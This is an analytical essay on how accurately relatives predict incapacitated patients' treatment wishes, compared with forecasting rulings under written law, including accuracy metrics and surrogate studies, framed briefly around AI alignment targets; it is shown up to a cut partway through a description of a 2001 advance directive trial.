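# Personal familiarity and codified rules as sources of reliable judgment

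## What is compared and how predictions are scored

Researchers have measured how well people predict someone else's decisions in two settings that are rarely studied together. In hospitals, relatives draw on their long acquaintance with an unconscious or confused patient to tell doctors what the patient would want. Lawyers and traders forecast how courts will rule under written law, relying mostly on public texts and past rulings. The accuracy of each group bears on whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system should be designed to do what a particular person would want or to follow law and written principles.

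Suppose a doctor asks a daughter whether her father, unconscious after a stroke, would want a ventilator. He never wrote down his wishes, but she has forty years of conversation to go on, including how he talked about his brother's last months in hospital. Now suppose a lawyer has a client who wants to keep two beehives in a suburban garden. A state statute forbids "livestock" on residential lots, and the client asks whether a court would count bees. The lawyer has never met the judge, but she has the text, a few rulings on hens and pigs, and some sense of how the state's courts treat old statutes.

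### The people and the rules

The daughter is a surrogate, a person, usually a relative, who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. Hospitals often need surrogates. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when a key decision is due. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that in US intensive care, at least 70% of deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

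The law requires the daughter to choose what her father would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute for US states to adopt, requires a surrogate to follow the patient's directions and any other goals and wishes that she knows or can reasonably find out. She may use her own view of his best interest only if she can find out none of these. The official comment adds that she must put his wishes first even where they conflict with hers. Utah's version took effect on 1 January 2026 (Utah Code, *Default surrogate*, 2025).

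If the father had planned ahead, he might have left an advance directive, a document in which a person states treatment wishes or names a surrogate before losing the capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the usual order of priority as an advance directive if there is one, then substituted judgment, then best interests.

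A codified rule is a written, public norm that an official or a machine has the job of applying to cases. The livestock statute and the model act's section on surrogates are both examples. The section on surrogates slightly complicates any simple contrast between knowing people and following rules, because a legislature can write down "do what this patient would have wanted", but the rule then works only as well as somebody knows the patient.

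Lawyers also use "rule" in a narrower sense, as the opposite of a "standard". "No more than four hens per lot" is a precise rule; "no animal that unreasonably disturbs the neighbours" is a broad standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. Rules therefore take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separately treats precision, which is how finely a law distinguishes one sort of conduct from another. Both timing and precision affect prediction. A lawyer whose client owns five hens hardly needs to forecast anything under the four-hen rule, but under the "unreasonably disturbs" standard she has to guess what a judge will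 think of the noise. Substituted judgment is a standard, since the act leaves the surrogate to work out its content at the bedside.

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. An alignment target is what designers want a system to aim at, such as a person's wishes, the law or a written set of principles. Aiming at a user's wishes is much like the daughter's task, while aiming at the law is like the lawyer's task or possibly the judge's, which is different from the lawyer's.

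### Three questions

In both settings, "What is the right answer here?" can mean what a person would choose, what a rule requires when applied correctly, or what an official will actually decide.

An unconscious patient cannot say what treatment he would choose. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that most researchers therefore use hypothetical scenarios. These researchers ask a patient who can still answer what he would want, and separately ask his surrogate to predict his answer. In one scenario, the patient has had a major stroke and has been in a coma on a breathing machine for a few months, and the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. The researchers ask whether he would want the doctor to try to revive him if his heart stopped. They then score the surrogate on whether her prediction matches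 his questionnaire answer, which stands in for the choice he could not make while unconscious.

A deeper problem is whose choice counts when a patient's preferences change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who, while well, finds the idea of life with dementia degrading and asks not to have her life prolonged in that state. Later, with dementia, she enjoys gardening and music and no longer minds. A surrogate could predict the earlier self's choice perfectly and be wrong about the later self's, or the reverse. Substituted judgment normally favours the earlier self, but philosophers dispute whether it should.

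What a rule requires is a different sort of question. In his chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that law has to refer mainly to classes of people, acts and things, so it depends on a widely shared ability to recognise particular cases as members of a class. Nearly everyone recognises a pig as livestock, but bees are harder to classify. A researcher can write an answer key for easy cases and mark people against it, but competent lawyers disagree about the correct answers in hard cases.

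Predictions of what an official will decide are the easiest of the three to score. A court, for example, rules on a given day and the ruling is public, so anyone can check whether the prediction was right.

Much of the argument about whether the last two questions are distinct goes back to *The Path of the Law* (1897), a paper by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. Holmes wrote that to know the law and nothing else, you should look at it as a "bad man" would. Such a man has no interest in axioms or moral duties, but wants to know whether the courts will fine him or lock him up. Holmes adopted this view and defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact", which *The Descending Trail* (1997) calls the prediction theory of law.

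Lawyers train in logic and judges write their decisions in its language, but Holmes thought those decisions rest on the judge's view, often unconscious, of which social aims matter more. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he wrote. One judge can reason from the livestock statute to a ban on bees, and another can reach the opposite result, without either making a logical error. A forecaster who knows only the statute therefore lacks part of what produces the ruling.

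His best illustration is a contract to deliver a lecture that names no date. One party takes it to mean within a week, and the other takes it to mean whenever he is ready. The court holds them both to a reasonable time, which neither had in mind. Someone who knew both men intimately could have reported exactly what each wanted and still been wrong about the ruling.

Hart thought Holmes's prediction theory went too far. He imagined a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer announces. In an ordinary game the scorer's word may be final, but he is still trying to apply a scoring rule and can get it wrong. Hart allowed that judges have some discretion, and *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that he went on describing law as incomplete, with gaps that judges fill by making new law. But he denied that this turned adjudication into scorer's discretion. The prediction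 theory also doesn't help a judge who wonders what the law is, because it only offers her a forecast of her own ruling.

I think most readers would agree that Hart has the stronger argument, at least for ordinary cases. In the case of the bees, there may be no correct answer until a court decides.

A good record of forecasting court decisions is evidence about the third question only. A lawyer might forecast well by knowing the judges' habits, with little help from the statute, while one who reads the statute correctly might forecast badly because the court keeps getting it wrong.

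### Scoring the predictions

Suppose that 100 patients say whether they would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped, and 100 surrogates predict the answers. Eighty patients refuse and 20 want it. The surrogates are right about 68 of the 80 and 10 of the 20. (The numbers are invented, though real surrogates do not do much better.)

| | Patient refuses | Patient wants it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
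| Surrogate predicts "refuses" | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| Surrogate predicts "wants it" | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Percent agreement, or plain accuracy, is (68 + 10) / 100, or 78%. A base-rate predictor, which ignores the individual and always gives the most common answer for that kind of case, does slightly better. Here it predicts "refuses" in all 100 cases and scores 80%.

The skill score is accuracy minus base-rate accuracy, divided by 1 minus base-rate accuracy. A perfect predictor gets 1, and a predictor that only matches the base rate gets 0. The surrogates get (0.78 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −0.10. Weather forecasters use the same construction. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, gives the general form, in which any simple forecast can take the place of the base rate.

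The surrogates do know something about what patients want. When they predict "wants it", they are right 10 times in 22, or 45%, while only 20% of patients in general want it. But 45% is still less than half, so they would score better by predicting "refuses" for all 22. They would lose 10 correct answers and gain 12, which would erase their two-point deficit. To beat the base rate, a predictor has to be right more than half the time when departing from the common answer, which is hard when 80% of patients give that answer.

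Kappa detects the knowledge that the skill score misses. It measures agreement beyond what two sets of answers with the same totals would reach by chance. If the surrogates had assigned their 78 "refuses" and 22 "wants it" at random, they would have matched the patients 0.78 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.20 = 66.8% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.34. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest thinking about kappa in terms of disagreements. The surrogates made 22 errors, roughly a third fewer than the 33 or so expected by chance. Kappa depends heavily on how chance is defined. If it meant tossing a fair coin for each patient, kappa would be 0.56 on the same data.

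A kappa above zero does not show what a prediction was based on, either. The daughter may be using something only she knows about her father, or his age and religion, which a stranger could look up. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* points out that in the surrogate studies generally, it is unclear how much of the prediction rests on knowledge of the patient and how much on a background that families or whole societies share.

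A famous real example of this pattern dates from 1884, when Sergeant John Finley issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in regions of the United States. He was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, shows that the forecasts still had real skill, since Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes. His kappa, calculated from the table in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, is about 0.36, close to that of the invented surrogates. His skill score against "no tornado" is −0.86, partly because tornadoes were so rare. A baseline of 98.2% leaves only 1.8 percentage points for improvement, so even a small shortfall produces a large negative score.

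Most people would still rather have Finley's forecasts than a constant forecast of "no tornado", because a missed tornado does more harm than a false alarm. Accuracy, skill score and kappa all count the two kinds of error equally. In the hospital example, following the base-rate predictor would deny resuscitation to all 20 patients who want it. Following the surrogates would deny it to 10 and impose it on 12 who do not want it. Which is worse depends on how one weighs an unwanted death against an unwanted resuscitation, and accuracy figures cannot determine that.

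The skill score also compares predictors with 100% accuracy, which may not be attainable. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out that 55% accuracy is striking for stock prices but dismal for the motion of the Earth. They propose measuring a predictor's improvement over a naive rule as a share of the achievable improvement.

For surrogates, the retest ceiling is a natural estimate of the highest achievable accuracy. It is set by how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. Suppose that interviewers return to the 100 patients a month later and find that five refusers and five of the others have switched. The totals are still 80 and 20, but only 90 patients gave the same answer twice. A surrogate who had memorised every first answer would score 90% on the second round. A surrogate who scores 85% has a skill score of only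 0.25, but has covered half the distance between the 80% base rate and the 90% ceiling.

A surrogate can slightly exceed this ceiling. If each patient has a settled view and gives the opposite answer one time in twenty, two interviews will match about 90% of the time, while a surrogate who knows the settled view will match the patient's answer 95% of the time. Real patients may be much less settled. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies and found 10 in which at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. This does not imply a ceiling of 50%, because the reviewers counted anyone who changed even once, and studies with more interviews found more change. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* reports that people change their minds more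 often about treatments they have not covered in an advance directive, which is worrying because those are the decisions for which doctors most need a surrogate. There is no easy equivalent of the retest for courts, since a court seldom decides the same case twice.

Finally, calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often predictions come true. Suppose 50 of the surrogates are 90% sure and 41 of them are right, while the other 50 are 70% sure and 37 are right. Average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 78%, so the group looks well calibrated. But the more confident surrogates, whom a doctor would probably rely on most, are wrong 18% of the time rather than the 10% they expected. A predictor can also be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual patients. One that gives every patient an 80% chance of refusing is perfectly calibrated here, because 80% of them refuse.

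### Reliable in other ways

Accuracy and consistency are both measures of reliable judgment. Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish between whether one observer gives the same answer twice and whether different observers give the same answer. Judges who treat like cases alike are consistent even if lawyers find their decisions hard to predict. Consistency can also be easy to achieve, since the base-rate predictor gives the same answer every time.

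Accountability concerns whether someone has to answer for the decision. The model act makes the surrogate a fiduciary, who owes the patient care and loyalty, and a higher court can reverse a judge whose reasons do not hold up. Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether it matters more which treatment decisions get made or who makes them, and they think the answer will take moral argument as well as data. Lantos argues in *Substituted Judgment* that the evidence has undermined the moral basis of substituted judgment. He would look instead to community norms about a patient's best interest, or to the patient's dignity and life story. On his view, accuracy scores measure how well surrogates do something that medicine should stop asking of them. A father who simply wants his daughter to be the one who decides might not care much about her score.

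## Questionnaire studies of relatives, partners and friends

Most of the evidence on how well people know each other's wishes comes from paired questionnaires, in which one person answers for themselves and another, usually a spouse or adult child, predicts their answers.

Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, ran a fairly typical study of this kind with 64 Swiss families (253 people). They randomly picked one member of each family to play the patient and answer 24 questions in a separate room. Each question paired one of eight states of health with one of three life-threatening complications. One question was whether the patient would want antibiotics for pneumonia if an accident had left him in a persistent vegetative state. The rest of the family predicted the patient's answers, first individually and then, after a break, as a group. Some families spent an hour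 and a half discussing their predictions, so they seem to have taken the task seriously.

### Right about two times in three

Researchers usually quote a figure of 68% for how often surrogates correctly predict what a patient would want. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review in which Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies. Those studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 paired answers, or seven to eight per pair. More than nine in ten scenarios involved a treatment the patient would need to stay alive.

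A pooled figure like this depends heavily on which questions the researchers asked. In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues used the same studies to compare surrogates with a simple statistical rule, but only some of the scenarios had enough detail for the comparison. On those scenarios, surrogates were right 78% of the time, ten points above the pooled figure, although they knew the patients no better. The researchers suspected that these questions were easier, since many concerned the patient's current health or familiar situations such as coma.

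Frey and colleagues sorted their 24 scenarios by how the patients had answered. In eight scenarios, more than two-thirds of patients wanted treatment, and predictions were right 85% of the time on average. In another eight, more than two-thirds refused it, and accuracy was 70%. Patients were more evenly split on the remaining eight, where accuracy was 60%.

Relatives' knowledge of what people in general want would explain much of this pattern. Nearly everyone wants treatment if they have kidney failure, and nearly everyone refuses it if they have a brain tumour that leaves them needing heavy nursing. A relative can predict those choices without special insight into the patient. But general knowledge does not explain why accuracy was 15 points higher when most patients wanted treatment than when most refused it.

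To explain that gap, Frey and colleagues used signal detection analysis, which measures how well a predictor can tell patients who want treatment from those who do not, separately from any general tendency to answer "treat". Across all the scenarios, relatives told the two groups apart better than chance, but they leaned towards treatment when in doubt. On the eight evenly split scenarios, families who pooled their views clearly beat chance, but individual relatives did not. That is discouraging, because personal knowledge should matter most when patients disagree with each other. However, the study included only 64 families, and a larger one might have found some ability in individual relatives.

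### Chosen surrogates, next of kin and doctors

The 2006 review found that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law. In the Swiss families, the patient's chosen surrogate was right 68% of the time, and the relative whom Swiss law would have appointed was right 70% of the time. A family member picked at random would have been right 67% of the time.

This is a weaker test of choice than it looks, since the chosen surrogate and the legal default were the same person in 41% of the families. But the result for the random relative is harder to dismiss. Either family members all know about the same amount, or people choose a surrogate for reasons other than expected accuracy. They might want someone who is calm or who will stand up to doctors. When Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 older people how they would want such decisions made, a chosen surrogate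 was the most popular option in both groups.

Families who discussed the questions together were right 71% of the time, and a simulated majority vote did about as well. Votes tied 17% of the time, and Frey and colleagues counted ties as refusals of treatment. Counting them as requests for treatment would have cut the vote's accuracy to 64%, because relatives already overestimated how often patients wanted treatment.

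Shalowitz and colleagues report that doctors were less accurate than relatives in several studies. The gap may be small. Frey and colleagues cite a study by Uhlmann and others in which doctors were right 65% of the time on similar scenarios, only a few points below the Swiss relatives, but they warn that comparisons across studies are unreliable because the scenarios differ. A doctor has usually known the patient for far less time than a spouse has. If the spouse is only slightly more accurate, either people learn little about treatment wishes from long acquaintance, or a doctor's experience with other patients makes up for most of what he does not know about this one.

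Some relatives may judge a patient's wishes better than others. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles on how well surrogates understand what people with dementia want. In Zettel-Watson's 2008 study of 249 couples, wives were right 74% of the time and husbands 69%. The difference was larger for the Alzheimer's disease scenario, at 70% against 59%. Parks and others found in 2011 that spouses' predictions came closer to the patient's answers than adult children's did, and that families with little conflict predicted more accurately. However, a Swiss survey of couples, described below, found no clear difference between men and women on exact matches or on treatment questions.

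### The spread behind the average

Of the 34 articles that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, 26 tested how well surrogates could predict a patient's values or treatment wishes, in most cases by comparing their answers with the patient's. Some patients had dementia, and others imagined having it. Among the studies that reported accuracy as a percentage, the median was 71%, and about half of the figures lay between 64% and 75%. The median is close to the 2006 review's average, but the figures ranged from 33% to 100%.

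Both of those extremes appear in a 2009 trial by Volandes and others, which had only 14 pairs. Eight surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia, and all of them predicted correctly. The other six heard a verbal description, and two of them were right. The researchers offered only three broad approaches to care, which made a perfect score easier to reach than in studies with a long list of treatments. Eight people are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the trial raises the possibility that some wrong predictions come from misunderstanding the illness rather than the patient.

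Accuracy also varies a lot within studies. Clayton and colleagues report that 60 pairs in a 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft averaged 63%, but accuracy on individual scenarios ran from 17% to 97%. Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs averaged 66% and ranged from 37% to 73%. In Bravo's 2017 study of 235 pairs, surrogates were right 71% of the time about severe dementia and only 36% of the time about a stroke, though they presumably knew the patients equally well in both cases. So it makes little sense to treat surrogates' accuracy as a fixed property of relatives.

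People can also predict most of a patient's answers correctly while knowing almost nothing about her individual views. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* (Hara, Ajitomi and colleagues, 2026) compared 218 patients with 324 people they had named as able to speak for them. Nearly all of these people were relatives, and only 14 were friends or unmarried partners. The researchers gave each patient a list of 14 priorities in life and asked which were important to her, then asked the people she had named to predict her answers.

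Independence in daily activities was important to 88% of the patients. Patients and families agreed about it 69% of the time, but kappa was 0.03, hardly better than chance. The highest kappa on the list was 0.32, for support from religious or spiritual beliefs. When a patient had several family respondents, Hara and colleagues counted the family as saying "important" if any of them did, so the kappas do not measure exactly how well one relative knows one patient.

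Relatives and friends underestimated how much patients cared about not being a burden and overestimated how much they cared about living longer. Only 52% of relatives and friends thought the patient cared about not being a burden to her family, while 74% of patients said they did. 52% also thought living longer was important to her, compared with 37% of patients. In a 2019 dementia study by Miller, included in Clayton and colleagues' review, relatives also underestimated how much patients minded being a burden. Perhaps people who are willing to provide care find it hard to believe how much the other person dislikes needing it.

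Together with the Swiss families' lean towards treatment, this suggests that relatives tend to err on the side of keeping the patient alive. But in a 2010 study by Schmid, also in the dementia review, white surrogates whose families had planned little for future care tended to predict too much treatment, while Black surrogates in the same position tended to predict too little.

### Feeling that one knows

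*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell how well they know their partner's wishes. This matters because a surrogate who knows when she is guessing could warn the doctor. The study analysed 667 respondents to a 2019–2020 national survey of Swiss people aged 50 and over, all of whose partners had also taken part.

Respondents rated how important 11 things would be to their partner in the last six months of life, such as being free of pain or choosing where to die, on a four-point scale from "very important" to "not important". On average, they matched their partner's own rating exactly on 5.1 of the 11 items and chose the same side of the scale as their partner on 8.6. They also answered three questions about medical treatment and got an average of 1.9 right.

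Couples' accuracy on individual items ranged from 35% to 81%. The highest figure was for a question about whether the partner would refuse all life-prolonging measures after an accident, stroke or heart attack that had left them incapacitated, with recovery unlikely. Because 94.6% of respondents said that they themselves would refuse, a stranger who answered "refuse" for everyone would have been right about 95% of the time. Some of the gap comes from the roughly 10% of respondents who ticked "I have no idea". Without them, the couples were right about 91% of the time, still below the stranger's score.

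More than 80% of respondents felt that they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who said they knew their partner's general wishes "very well" matched about 0.7 more of the 11 items than those who said they knew them poorly or not at all, but those who said "rather well" did not do reliably better than the bottom group. When Meier and colleagues counted only whether answers fell on the same side of the scale, even the "very well" group had no clear advantage.

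On medical treatment, people who felt they knew scored about half a point higher out of three. Part of this seemingly large difference may reflect willingness to answer rather than accuracy, because "no idea" earned no point and people who feel they do not know are presumably more likely to tick it.

In practice, a partner's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because so many partners are confident. Those who believed they knew their partner's wishes were still wrong about 42% of the time on whether choosing where to die mattered to that partner. A doctor who trusted only confident partners would exclude fewer than one in five, and those who remained would make nearly as many mistakes as the whole group.

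Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, found a similar problem among dating couples and college roommates, whom they asked about matters such as a partner's sexual history and favourite activities. People who had been together longer or were more involved with each other felt surer of their impressions but were not consistently more accurate. Swann and Gill argue that people's confidence depends on how rich their impressions are. After three years with someone, a person has many stories about them and can easily picture how they would react to something, even if that picture is wrong.

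### Forty years of marriage

Medical questionnaires are a hard test of personal knowledge, because most couples seldom discuss treatments such as ventilators. But they eat together every day, so if long acquaintance makes people better at predicting each other, it should improve their predictions about food.

Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010), in *Older but not wiser*, compared 38 younger couples, together for about two years on average, with 20 older couples, together for about 41 years. Each person rated 118 items (40 dishes, 40 films and 38 designs for small kitchens) on a four-point scale from "don't like it at all" to "like it very much", and then predicted their partner's ratings. The researchers chose fairly obscure items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that people would have to infer their partner's opinions instead of remembering them.

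Overall, 40.2% of predictions were exactly right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The younger couples scored 42.2% and the older ones 36.5%. Couples did best on food, at 46%, and worst on kitchens, at 33%. Strong likes and dislikes were easier to predict than mild ones.

The scores look worse against the standards from the previous section. A base-rate predictor using the most common rating for each item in the partner's age group would have been right 40.6% of the time for the younger people and 44.1% for the older ones. This gives the younger couples a skill score of about 0.03 and the older couples about −0.14. The comparison is slightly unfair to the couples, because the researchers calculated the most common ratings from the same ratings being predicted. That matters more for the older group, which had only 40 participants, but it probably does not account for the older couples'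 gap of more than seven percentage points.

Six to eight weeks later, 100 of the 116 participants rated everything again, and they gave exactly the same rating only 53% of the time. The 40% accuracy in predicting a partner's ratings is therefore less poor than it looks, since people often failed to match even their own earlier ratings. But participants estimated that they had got 62% of their partner's ratings right, a higher rate than the partners themselves achieved when they repeated the ratings.

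Older and younger people were about equally confident, although the older ones were less accurate. Within the older group, women expected to get 69% right and men 56%, but their accuracy did not differ. The older couples may have done worse because long-married people stop paying attention when they think they already know. Or they may have grown up in a generation that was never especially good at this, or had poorer memory or hearing. The researchers tested each couple at one stage of life, so they could not separate these explanations.

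A much larger study suggests the opposite. Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter (2018), in *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples*, used a representative German sample of 2,854 people living with their partners. Each person rated six foods from a set of 18 ordinary ones, such as honey, peanuts and tofu sausage, on a seven-point scale and predicted their partner's ratings. The average prediction was about one point off, and couples who had been together longer were slightly more accurate. Age made no further difference once the researchers accounted for relationship length.

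Couples who had been together 30 years longer had an error only about 0.15 points smaller on the seven-point scale. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict with the earlier result, including that study's small convenience sample and unusual dishes. People in new relationships may also be unusually attentive to each other, they note, which would have made the younger couples hard to outperform. They cite Fletcher and Kerr's meta-analysis of 27 studies, which found no link between accuracy and relationship length.

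The German sample deserves more weight than the 58 couples, so the claim that people get worse at predicting their partner over the decades is probably wrong. The evidence supports at most a very slow improvement. People seem to learn most of what they will learn about a partner's tastes fairly early, and after that mainly become more familiar with what they already know.

### When projection works

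Projection is predicting that another person shares one's own wishes. It has a bad reputation in the surrogate literature because a daughter who projects gives the doctor her own wishes as if they were her father's. But projection is a reasonable way to guess when a person has no better information, because her own answer is a sample of one from the people around her and so is some evidence of what others would say.

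How well projection works depends on how alike the two people are. If a husband and wife give the same answer to 74% of the questions, a wife who always projects will be right 74% of the time. Even strangers can do fairly well by projecting. Suppose 80% of people refuse a treatment and 20% want it. Two people picked at random will both refuse it 64% of the time and both want it 4% of the time, so each could predict the other's answer with 68% accuracy. These numbers are invented, and the match with the average in the 2006 review is a coincidence, but the example shows that people can reach 68% accuracy without knowing anything about each other.

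In that example, always predicting "refuse" would be right 80% of the time, so projection would beat the base rate only for pairs who agreed more than 80% of the time. If people were split evenly, the base-rate prediction would be right 50% of the time, while a couple who agreed on 65% of questions could reach 65% by projecting. Projection is therefore most useful when people in general disagree but the two people are alike.

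The couples who rated food, films and kitchens gave the same rating as their partners on 34.5% of items, only slightly more than the 30.5% for random people of the opposite sex in the same age group. If they had simply assumed that their partners' ratings matched their own, their predictions would have been right 34.5% of the time, less often than they actually were. Their predictions were right 57% of the time when the partners' ratings matched and 31% when they differed.

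Scheibehenne and colleagues found that older people too often assumed their partners' ratings would match their own. On items where the partners differed, older participants wrongly predicted their own rating 48% of the time, compared with 37% for younger participants. On items where partners agreed, the two age groups were about equally accurate, so the older couples' disadvantage came from the items on which they differed.

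Similarity also makes it hard to tell how much of a good prediction comes from knowing the other person. In *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (1987), Hoch asked people to predict others' attitudes, interests and purchases. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that people's predictions for their own spouse had a correlation of 0.51 with the spouse's real answers, compared with 0.08 for predictions about the average American consumer. (A correlation of 1 means that predictions and answers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) This gap is weaker evidence for personal knowledge than it looks, because people tend to marry people like themselves. Somebody who wrote down her own opinions would probably also do better on her husband than on the average American. Hoch was among the researchers who found that predictions are more accurate when people are more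 alike.

In medicine, the question of projection can also be confused with the question of whether surrogates act on their predictions at all. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, recruited 153 British adults in relationships. Each participant imagined a life-threatening illness and a burdensome treatment whose chance of restoring normal health fell in steps from 90% to 10%. If the treatment failed, the patient would survive but would be confined to bed in one scenario and unaware of their surroundings in the other. Participants said how low the odds could go before they would refuse the treatment. They answered once for themselves, once on their partner's behalf and once as a prediction of their partner's choice.

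On average, people's predictions for their partner did not differ reliably from their choices for themselves. Projection would produce this result, but so would a group in which half thought their partner wanted more treatment than they did and half thought their partner wanted less. Batteux and colleagues also found that people's predictions helped to explain what they chose for their partner even after accounting for their choices for themselves, so at least some people saw a difference. The researchers did not ask the partners, so the study cannot show whether anyone was right.

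Its more worrying finding is that people choosing on their partner's behalf accepted treatment at odds about five percentage points lower than they predicted the partner would accept, and about seven points lower than they would accept for themselves. They chose to continue treatment past the point where they believed the partner would stop. Studies that ask surrogates only for predictions will miss this difference, and could make substituted judgment look more faithful than it is in practice.

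In Hara and colleagues' Japanese study, when patients and families disagreed about continuing treatment until the person was satisfied, the family was in favour and the patient was not in 88.5% of cases. But for the treatment questions, unlike the 14 priorities, the researchers asked relatives what they themselves would want the patient to receive. The figure therefore measures a conflict of wishes, and the relatives might have predicted the patient's answer well if asked.

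### Asking instead of imagining

An obvious remedy for projecting too much is to tell people to put themselves in the other person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this in the 25 experiments of *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), comparing participants told to take another person's perspective with participants given no such instruction. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting lies, and predicting a spouse's favourite activities and opinions about consumer matters.

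The instruction to imagine the other person's perspective did not consistently help, though most people expected it to. If anything, it made people slightly less accurate overall, and it sometimes made them more confident. It reduced their reliance on their own point of view, but whatever they used instead was no better. In the final experiment, people who could learn the other person's views through conversation became more accurate, while those who only tried to imagine them did not.

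This fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. A wife who thinks harder about what her husband would want, or imagines his reaction in more detail, is still working from the same memories. Doctors sometimes ask families to picture the patient in the room and say what he would tell them. That may help families focus on the patient instead of themselves, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to make their answers more accurate.

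Conversation does not necessarily give a surrogate the information they will later need. Telling a spouse what one would want after a stroke is harder than telling her which films one likes, because it involves medical facts that neither person may understand. The 2006 review found that earlier discussions of treatment did not improve surrogates' accuracy, and trials of advance directives have since examined this result more closely. Talking does seem to increase confidence. In Batteux and colleagues' survey, people who had discussed the end of life with their partner felt that they knew more about the partner's wishes, and those who felt this were surer that they had made the right decision, but their decisions did not follow their own predictions any more closely.

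### What a questionnaire leaves out

All the medical figures come from imagined illnesses. Shalowitz and colleagues think the figures may exaggerate how accurate surrogates are in hospital, where a frightened relative has to absorb medical facts. Real cases might also be easier in some ways. A doctor can explain the patient's actual condition and answer questions, and the details may remind a daughter of something her father once said, which a two-line scenario would not. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

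The people playing the patient may have no settled wishes to predict. In the Swiss family study, their average age was 41, and only two of the 64 had completed a living will. Some had probably never thought about whether they would want antibiotics in a vegetative state before the researchers asked. If a man makes up his answer on the spot, his wife's failure to predict it does not show that she knows him badly.

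Most of these studies also force a choice, whereas surrogates in hospital can admit that they do not know, call a relative or agree to try a ventilator for a week. Clayton and colleagues describe Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 couples, which counted uncertainty separately. Depending on the scenario, surrogates were wrong 12% to 22% of the time and unsure 11% to 16% of the time, which left 62% to 77% right. If the unsure surrogates had had to guess and half had guessed correctly, accuracy would have risen to between 70% and 82%, but a doctor would have had less idea of whom to trust because the results would no longer have shown who was unsure.

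The published figures may also be too high because of who takes part. Frey and colleagues recruited families through newspaper advertisements and similar appeals, which families who are not on speaking terms are unlikely to answer, and families with more conflict seem to predict less well. The Swiss couples came from a national survey, which is better, but both partners had to take part, and the researchers kept only the 667 of the 950 people in such couples who had complete data. Meier and colleagues also point out that some couples may have conferred over the answers.

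Using an incapacitated patient's earlier answers to represent what he would want now can also penalize a surrogate who knows him well. A wife may have noticed over months of illness that her husband no longer minds things he used to dread. If she bases her prediction on that change and it differs from his old answer, the study marks her wrong.

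## Trials and studies of written advance directives

A patient can spare his surrogate some guessing by writing down his wishes while he is well. An advance directive that gives treatment instructions, often called a living will, turns those wishes into a written rule that someone else applies when he can no longer explain it. Unlike a statute, the rule applies only to its author. Written rules should work well here, because the person who writes the rule is also the person whose wishes count.

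### The 2001 trial

By the end of the 1990s, US law and policy had favoured advance directives for years, but nobody had tested whether they helped surrogates predict what patients wanted. For *Advance directives as acts of communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses (62%) or children (29%). Each surrogate predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of nine illness scenarios. One scenario, according to American Medical News' *Defective directives?* (2009), was a six-week coma after a stroke, with a "very slight chance of recovery".

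The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. Surrogates in the control group made their predictions without a document. In the other four groups, the patient filled in a directive and the surrogate read it before making predictions. Two groups used a scenario-based directive, which asks what the patient would want in particular medical situations, and two used a value-based directive, which asks about more general values. For each type of directive, surrogates in one of the two groups also discussed it with the patient.

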